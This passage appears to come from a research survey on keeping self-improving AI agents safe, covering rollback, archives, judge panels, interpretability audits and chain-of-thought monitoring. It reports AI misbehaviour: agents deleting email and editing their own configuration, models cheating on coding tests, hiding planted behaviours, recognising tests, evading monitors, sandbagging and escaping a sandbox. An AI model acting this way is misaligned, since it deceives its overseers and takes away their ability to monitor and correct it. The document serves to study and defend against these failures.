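Restoring the software does not reverse what the agent did while the change was in service. Wang and Qi installed three accepted prompt changes and found that the changes altered the outcomes of 17 percent of tasks beyond normal variation. At a real airline, those outcomes could include refunds and cancelled bookings. The airline might recover a mistaken payment through a second transaction, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential file. It therefore needs to identify irreversible actions and put stricter controls on them before it installs a change. Gong and colleagues give the example of a faulty power-grid controller, where restoring an earlier version cannot by itself stop a blackout that is already spreading.

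The fault may also have spread to other parts of the system. Suppose the agent's stored permission check worked well for a month. The agent saved the method as a skill and wrote a note recommending it, and the company trained a successor on records of the agent's work. Restoring the old code leaves the skill, the note, the training data and the successor in place, so the agent may read its note and write the same fault again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback must cover such descendants too, and that the company should test them afterwards.

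Gong and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether a fault persists after its source is removed. Researchers introduce a fault, let the system adapt, then remove the source and keep everything else. If the unsafe behaviour continues, the system has retained it elsewhere. The researchers then repair the system and let it resume improving, because a fault that is absent just after the repair may return several rounds later.

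### Records of which change produced what

The company could restore the whole system to its state before the fault, but it would lose every useful change made since. To remove only the affected parts, it needs to know which notes, skills and models came from the faulty change.

*AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that gives each version a permanent identity and records every decision in a history that cannot be edited. The system can keep a version only if that exact version passed the tests. For the stored permission check, the record would also have to identify the rules in force during the test, because the rules changed while the program stayed the same.

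*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses such records to find the steps that depended on a faulty memory and repeat only the relevant ones. This took 76 percent fewer calls to the language model than repeating every step that could be run again, although a narrower repair can leave more chance for the fault to recur. *MemTX* (2026) limits the spread of faults earlier by separating storing a memory from relying on it. The agent can write down "approvals remain valid while the token is unchanged", but must wait for further checks before it takes an irreversible action based on that memory.

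Ordinary maintenance can destroy these records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its program for merging similar notes copied only a fixed list of fields. The program silently dropped other information about the notes' origins, including the count of evidence supporting each note. The developers added an automatic test that fails if a merge loses this information.

Even a complete record shows only where a fault could have spread. Two descendants may share a fault because one inherited it from the other, or because both learned it from the same bad task. Gong and colleagues therefore call for testing the descendants and recording which have passed and which have not been tested.

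## Keeping a varied population of versions and evaluators

A rollback helps only if the company has kept an older version worth restoring. The archives of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents hold every working version, whatever its score.

The archive mainly helps the search for better agents. A system that edits only its best version may reach a design that no single edit can improve, and get stuck there even if a much better one exists. Researchers call this *premature convergence*. Suppose the coding agent replaces its editing tool, but its prompts still describe the old one. Its score falls, so a system that keeps only the best version discards the new tool. An archive can keep the lower-scoring version, so a later edit can correct the prompts, and the corrected version may then score higher than the old one.

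Stored versions also give the company alternatives when the leading version fails. In the permission experiments, every archive whose selected program had become unsafe also held a correct program. But a large archive may not be varied. If 100 versions inherited the same stored permission check from one ancestor, they would all fail together. The versions in these archives also run on the same base model, so they may share its weaknesses even if their code differs greatly.

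### How Hyperagents chooses a parent

Hyperagents uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula with one change. The older program compared each score with a fixed midpoint of 0.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the average of the three highest scores in the archive as the midpoint:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

As before, *α* is a version's score and *n* its number of working children. The first factor, a *sigmoid*, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score increases, and *λ* = 10 sets how steeply. With scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the midpoint is 0.367:

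| Score | Working children | Sigmoid of the score | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.791 | 0.158 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 18% |

The leading version would have had a 52 percent chance of being chosen as a parent if it had no children, but after four children it is no more likely to be chosen than a version with less than half its score.

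The moving midpoint makes the rule stricter as the archive improves. Once the three best versions average 0.8, a childless version that scores 0.5 has about a tenth the weight of a childless version that scores 0.8. With the midpoint fixed at 0.5, it would have about half the weight. Weak versions stay in the archive, but the search uses them less and less unless it has already used the strong ones many times.

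### The test without an archive

Zhang and colleagues removed the archive to find out how much it contributes. Each new version then replaced its predecessor and automatically became the next parent. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Without an archive | With an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |
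| Robot reward design | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05). The paper-review gap is partly due to the formatting fault in the first agent, which the median run without an archive apparently never fixed. At least one run without an archive did fix it, since the interval extends to 0.560.

This control removed more than variety, because each new version became the next parent even if it was worse than the last one, so a single bad edit could undo earlier progress. The meta agent also normally reads old code and results from the archive, so it may have had less to learn from in this control. A cleaner test of variety would keep one version and replace it only when a new one scores higher, but none of the baselines does this. The experiment therefore shows that a system needs some way to return to good versions, but it gives weaker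 evidence that keeping many different versions is better than keeping only the best one.

An archive also doesn't guarantee that a system will escape a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine with a hand-customised proposal step had an archive, but on the robot task its agents often produced reward functions that only made the robot stand tall. The agents from Hyperagents almost always found reward functions that made it jump, which raises the torso further.

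### Scoring a version by its descendants

A version's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore choose parents by the results of their whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define a version's *clade metaproductivity* as the quality of the best agent that its clade is expected to contain by the end of the run:

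$$\text{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the final clade of version *a*, and *U* is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Under simplifying assumptions, such as repeatable tests and free proofs, a system that knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses

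$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by the clade so far}}{\text{tests taken by the clade so far}}$$

Suppose version A passes 30 of 50 tests, and each of its two children passes 10 of 25. Together, A and its children have passed 50 of 100, so the estimate for A's clade is 0.50. Version B passes 20 of 50, but its two children pass 20 of 25 and 18 of 25, so the estimate for its clade is 0.58. B is the more promising parent despite its own lower score.

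For each clade, the program draws a random success rate from the range that the results make plausible, then edits the version whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so the program sometimes chooses it over a clade with a higher estimate. The estimate is an average, so one bad child can lower it, even though the definition concerns the best descendant. The program reduces this problem by testing strong versions more often than weak ones.

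It also separates creating versions from testing them. It adds a version only when the number of versions is no more than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 versions, with an average of about 15 tests each. It doesn't run a fixed batch of further tests on a version that fails its first few.

Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's score predicted the best result among a version's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate, 0.44 for the score in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* and 0.29 for the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. With equal weights, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. To avoid circularity, the researchers left out the version's own results and the branch that contained its best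 descendant. The clade estimate still has an advantage because it uses evidence from other descendants, which a new version does not have.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and each ran 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that solved 34 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine found one that solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of the reduction comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

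Clade scoring does not make the search safer. If a version develops a shortcut past a permission check and the shortcut raises scores, that version gets credit for every descendant that inherits it. The pooled results also need a common standard, so a later paper, *who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026), combines clade scoring with a frozen evaluator.

### How many judges a panel is worth

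Variety among evaluators serves a different purpose. As with the two reviewers of a change, extra judges help only if their mistakes differ. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the *effective number* of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. Ten judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

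In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

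Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. People's errors also overlap, but less. Human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on the main set by the same measure.

Newer models do not seem to differ more from one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. The table combines their results with Kohli's. *Open-weight* models have weights that anyone can download, and *frontier* models are the most capable.

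| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel from seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier judges come from different companies and are 91 to 93 percent accurate, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different providers helped little. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, because a frontier judge and an open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier judges on one dataset (91.5 versus 93.3 percent) and more accurate on another (71.3 versus 68.0 percent). The effective number measures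 only independence, so the company also has to check accuracy.

Wrong reference answers could account for part of the 0.56, because accurate judges would all appear to fail on the same mislabelled cases. If two judges each erred independently on 5 percent of cases and 4 percent of the labels were wrong, each would appear about 91 percent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for the open-weight judges, but those judges err on more than a third of cases, so a few bad labels affect their correlation much less.

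*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a much larger comparison, covering the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

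They also found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is mistaken.

The evaluators in an archive may not be very independent if they all descend from one model. In Hossain's experiments, two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

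Shared errors also affect acceptance tests. If ten judges vote on 100 tasks, the company has 100 observations with somewhat less noise, but it may mistakenly treat the votes as 1,000 separate observations. In repeated samples of 100 tasks, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result 79 percent of the time when they counted every vote separately, compared with 52 percent when they counted each task once. The company should therefore combine the votes on each task before running the test.

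### When a model trains on its own output

Training the base model on its own fixes can make it lose variety too. Suppose each round of training uses 100 fixes written by the current model. A technique that appears in 1 percent of the model's fixes has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being missing from those 100. The next model may then never use it, in which case later rounds will contain no examples to relearn it from. Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*.

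In the simplest model of the process, each new model reproduces exactly the mix of techniques in its training set. Let *H* be the chance that two randomly chosen fixes use different techniques, and *N* the number of examples per round. On average, after *t* rounds,

$$H_t=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

After 100 rounds, variety falls to 37 percent of its original level with 100 examples per round, but only to 90 percent with 1,000. Real models may slow this decline by reinventing lost techniques, or speed it up by favouring their most common answers. An evaluator that accepts only one style of fix would also speed it up.

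Some evidence suggests that models do favour common answers. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024, not the team behind *Statistical Gödel Machines*), who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on. Changing the prompts or the randomness of the output did not solve the problem, which was worse in models trained on human feedback. This finding compares one model with its training data, so it does not show how quickly repeated self-training would reduce variety. Keeping the original human-written fixes in every training set would at least prevent the techniques in them from disappearing from the data.

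### Does variety make a system less safe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a search for novelty makes a system harder to control. They are concerned with *open-ended* systems, which keep producing results that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. Let *M*ₜ be what the observer knows at time *t*, *A* a later result and *L* the error in predicting it. Novelty then means that for every later time *t′* there is a still later time *t\** with

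$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t'})]<\mathbb{E}[L(M_t,A_{t^*})]$$

An observer who stops learning in March will eventually see results that are harder to predict than April's. A safety test from March may not cover these later results.

The same definition also requires that an observer's predictions improve as the observer keeps learning. The argument therefore supports testing repeatedly, but it supports slowing the search only if the system changes faster than people can update their tests. The argument applies less strongly to the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which choose parents by a fixed benchmark. Sheth and colleagues say a fixed objective makes behaviour easier to predict, and they place many current systems between static and fully open-ended.

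Their real examples come from OpenClaw, a long-running software agent. One agent deleted a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another added instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. These cases illustrate the danger of unsupervised change, but neither involves an archive, so they are weak evidence against keeping a varied population.

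The archive in *Darwin Gödel Machine* admits versions based on whether they work, not whether they are safe. An unsafe version can therefore stay there for many rounds and become a parent because it has few children. Sheth and colleagues also warn that a search for diversity can lead into unsafe regions. They suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much can change in one step. Both limits would also exclude some of the unusual versions that an archive is meant to preserve.

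However, a stored version does harm only if someone runs it or the system builds on it. The company could keep a version that fails a security test for study, but not deploy it or use it as a parent for new versions. The search might then lose a useful ancestor. Letting the model repair the version first would reduce that loss, although weaker models often left such faults in place in the permission experiments.

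Supporters of open-ended search reply that it can improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues agree but say that the same process can produce failures in conditions nobody has tested. They are less persuaded that groups of agents will learn to cooperate without imposed rules, since cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last elsewhere. Some critics fear that safety rules will be futile or slow useful research. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want risk analysis before deployment, not a broad limit on development.

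The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also say that researchers must pursue safety and open-endedness together. They regard solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

### What has to exist before wider editing

The company doesn't need a large archive before it opens more components to editing. Without one, the agent may improve more slowly or get stuck, but the permissions, acceptance tests and validated rollback still work. A rollback needs only one stored version that passes the current tests, though a second with a different design would make a pause less likely.

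Independent evaluation matters earlier. Before the company counts three model judges as three approvals for a new updater, it should measure on the anchor how often they make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, a fourth similar judge would raise the effective number of independent judges only from about 1.4 to 1.5. A test that runs the code, or a person who examines different evidence, would probably add more.

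The company also has to save the original weights and human-written examples before the first round of self-training. It can start an archive of agents at any time, but it may be unable to recover a technique that has disappeared from both the model and its data.

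## Edits to model weights and what interpretability tools can check

The company can undo a round of self-training if it has saved the original weights, but someone has to notice that the round did harm. Harm is harder to notice in weights than in code. An engineer who reviews a new editing tool can read every line, find the one that skips a permission check and delete it. But if the company trains the base model on the agent's successful fixes, and a few of those fixes skip the check, the model may learn to skip it too, and the engineer can't find that habit by reading the weights.

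Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that appears in an experiment below, has 70 billion weights. Reading one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Smaller edits are no easier to read. *LoRA*, a common training method, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to a table of weights *W*:

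$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* has 8,000 rows and 64 columns, and *A* has 64 rows and 8,000 columns, they contain about 1 million numbers in total, but their product can change every number in *W*.

### Effects beyond the training task

Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* a finished language model (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave harmful advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

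Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause inside the model by comparing its *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, before and after narrow training. The shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on the evaluation questions, which suggests that the training changed something the model uses in many situations. For one training task, they also tried different learning schedules, but found none that convincingly taught the task equally well with less broad damage.

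*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that is closer to the coding agent. The model first read synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then went through reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent, so a company that tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

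Checking the training data may not be enough either. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small open-weight model.

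A self-improving system that trains on its own output is in the same position as the student. The company could read every fix in the training set, find nothing wrong and still pass on a bad habit. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, as its title indicates. If so, a different training method might avoid it. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

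Weights are also harder to repair than code, because it is hard to roll back a training round and keep the useful part of it. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that some planted behaviours survive later safety training. They also cite work on the internal features behind a model's refusals. These features interact and partly duplicate one another, so it is difficult to correct one without disturbing or missing others.

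### Comparing a model before and after training

One way to find out what training changed is to run the old and new models on the same *n* texts and average the difference in their activations *h*:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_{\text{new}}(x_i)-h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right]$$

The result, *δ*, is a list of numbers that represents a direction of change. A researcher or another language model then tries to describe that direction in words.

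*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent result, from Minder and colleagues (2025). An agent that compared activations inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. But narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so the method may do worse when an unwanted behavior develops gradually from varied training.

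Identifying the subject is also not enough. If the company trains on bug fixes, the comparison should show that the model handles bug fixes differently, but it would also have to show that the model now skips permission checks.

### Reading concepts inside the model

Other tools examine one model at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activations into a short list of active features, which people or models label with topics such as "AI regulation". In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, and compare the model's answers with and without it.

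Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say now or later. For layer *ℓ* of the network, it uses the average effect of a small change in the activations there on the final layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position *t* in each prompt, and every position *t′* from *t* onward. The model's output step then converts the result into a score for each word. Suppose an activation had two numbers, 4 and 1, instead of thousands. If a unit increase in the first raises the score for "fake" by 0.5 on average, and a unit increase in the second lowers it by 0.2, then "fake" scores 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8, ignoring a rescaling step. Averaging over many prompts separates the words the model is generally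 disposed to output from those it outputs only because of a particular context.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so a behavioural test alone would have put the rate at zero. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the model's activations, the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

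The lens also detected deliberately trained faults. At the start of MacDiarmid's cheating model's answers to 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "trick" and "secretly" ranked high in the lens's output. They almost never did for a model without that training. The words already ranked high after training on the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. For a second model, which researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring while hiding this aim, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. An older tool, the *logit lens*, showed neither word.

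In both cases the researchers knew what the model was hiding and could choose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick the revealing words out of long lists, most of which describe ordinary things. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it found no signal in the cheating model on prompts unrelated to coding. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised bad behaviour might become automatic and not show up in the lens. The lens could therefore miss a shortcut that has become routine for the coding agent over many rounds of training.

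### Audits for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* tests whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or writing code that contains the expected test answers. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, four for each behaviour.

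An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and can use one extra tool. It then submits ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any is right. The table gives average success rates over 16 audits per model.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes varied prompts, and the audited model produces the user's side of the chat | 53.2% |
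| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools don't look inside the model. Internal tools helped with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they lowered success by more than 3 points. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

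With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits of one model, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But it missed the behaviour of models that write test answers into their code, which is the kind of cheating the company would most want to find in its coding agent. The tool had pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, a directly relevant clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

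The scoring is generous because it allows ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Human auditors have sometimes done better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the hidden objective in an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025). But in another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

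It is uncertain whether these rates apply to faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the results of such audits can vary significantly with the training method. Natural faults could be harder to find because training may spread them more widely through the model, or easier because nobody trained the model to hide them.

### Reading the written reasoning

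Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this *chain of thought* along with the model's actions and report signs of misbehaviour. If a coding agent writes that it will fake a test result, the monitor may flag the plan before the agent edits anything. OpenAI calls a model *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can predict relevant properties of its behaviour.

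The evidence was encouraging for a time. OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. It presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as a safety advantage in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

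GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, largely removed that advantage. Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of how well a model can control what its reasoning contains, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that take little reasoning.

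These failures came mainly from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects better behaviour and how much reflects violations the monitor missed. A monitor that catches 80 percent of one model's violations and 40 percent of another's will flag half as many for the second, even if both misbehave equally often.

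The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes increased how much models can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase how well models control their written reasoning. A self-improving system that trains on its own output may therefore become harder to monitor even if nobody intends it. Astra also uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before the model writes a word. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

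### Why developers keep inspection tools out of training

If a tool can detect cheating, it seems natural to penalise whatever it flags during training. The difficulty is that a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the tool misses. Suppose the reward is the task score minus 8 for each flag:

| Behaviour | Task score | Chance of a flag | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
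|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| Open cheating | 10 | 90% | 10 | 2.8 |
| Hidden cheating | 10 | 10% | 10 | 9.2 |

With the penalty, hidden cheating receives the highest reward, whereas without it, training would not favor hidden cheating over open cheating. A penalty above 40 would give honest work the highest reward, but no penalty would be large enough if the tool never detected hidden cheating.

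The tool's reports also become much less informative. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model cheats. A clean report lowers that chance to about 2 percent if a cheating model would cheat openly, but only to 18 percent if training has taught it to hide the cheating.

The training against confession in *AuditBench* had a similar effect. Models learned to stop admitting their behaviour when questioned, but still showed it more often than the untrained model. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately included examples of the behaviour in this training. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to hide a behaviour it still has, but not how often this would happen by accident.

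OpenAI therefore tries to keep written reasoning out of the reward. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. One rule is that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Graders can still penalise cheating that shows in the model's actions.

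The rule is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during a limited part of the training of some released models. It said in an announcement, which CommunityOne reproduced in *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, that it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that monitorability had declined. Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed. A self-improving system that can change its own training process could make the same mistake, so the company needs access controls that stop graders from reading the reasoning, as well as a written rule.

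A tool's results can become unreliable even when they aren't part of the reward. If the company keeps retraining a model until the tool finds no problems, a faulty version may pass by chance, just as useless edits can pass when acceptance tests are repeated. The company can limit the number of attempts and keep a second tool that it doesn't use to decide when to stop. As with hidden tests, it should also withhold detailed reports from the updater.

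Gurnee and colleagues offer a reason not to ban all training that affects a model's inner workings. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding internal representations largely undid the improvement, so they apparently helped produce the good behaviour. Although the training did not reward a clean reading from the lens, an auditor who sees "honest" there afterwards should give it less weight, because the training put it there.

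### Must interpretability be reliable first?

One position is that a system should not edit its weights until people can reliably inspect the result. A weight edit may affect behaviour in any situation, but behavioural tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The blackmail experiment supports this position, as does the behaviour of MacDiarmid's model, which passed chat-like tests after safety training but still misbehaved in coding work.

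The opposing view is that such reliability is too far off to serve as a condition. An average success rate of 22 percent on the hardest planted faults is far too low to certify a model, and written reasoning is becoming less informative. Ordinary training also updates weights constantly, so a strict condition would stop far more than self-improvement. On this view, developers have to rely on many imperfect checks used together.

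OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that others can limit the harm if one fails. The monitoring layer starts with classifiers that read activations at every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring uses an estimated 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a real escape in September, it raised an alert within 15 minutes. Both cases involved conspicuous actions, so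 they provide little evidence of whether the system would detect a subtle change in a model's habits.

Layers of testing, like reviewers, help less when they share a weakness. If three tests each miss 30 percent of faults independently, all three miss the same fault only 2.7 percent of the time. But if the model detects the tests in a fifth of cases and behaves well on all three in those cases, the combined miss rate rises to about 22 percent.

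The layered approach is the more practical of the two today, but it still needs interpretability tools, because behavioural tests alone cannot show whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The J-lens seems better suited to this check than to searching for unknown faults, since auditors know in advance which words to look for. The company could block a weight edit when an internal tool raises an alarm, without approving edits just because the tool finds nothing.

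### What a usable requirement would specify

A requirement that interpretability tools be reliable should name the fault that the tool has to detect, such as a new tendency to skip permission checks, and the conditions under which the company measures the tool's success. Without these details, the requirement is too vague to enforce. The company would plant that fault in copies of its own base model, using several training methods, and would train some of the copies to hide it. It would mix in harmless copies to measure false alarms, and the auditors would not know which copies had the fault.

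To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool catches at least 90 percent of such faults, it must find all of 29 planted ones. A tool that catches exactly 90 percent would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). *AuditBench* has four models per behaviour, which is enough to compare tools in general but too few to certify one for a particular fault.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes two conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning. The developer must show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous abilities that the reasoning makes possible. The first condition is especially important because Astra's evasion seems to be easiest on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability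 tests, which other developers could run before and after each weight edit.

The company would have to repeat these measurements after large edits, because a tool calibrated on the old weights may give wrong results on the new ones. The company would also record every use of the tool during training, including failed attempts and any access by the updater. If the detection rate fell below the agreed level, the old weights would stay in service while people repaired the tool or found another check for that fault.

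## What AI developers require before models work on their successors

At OpenAI and Anthropic, models already write training code, run experiments and grade results, so they help determine the weights of later models. Both companies have policies for this work. Most of the rules depend on how capable a model is, and few on which part of the process it can edit.

### How much of the research models do

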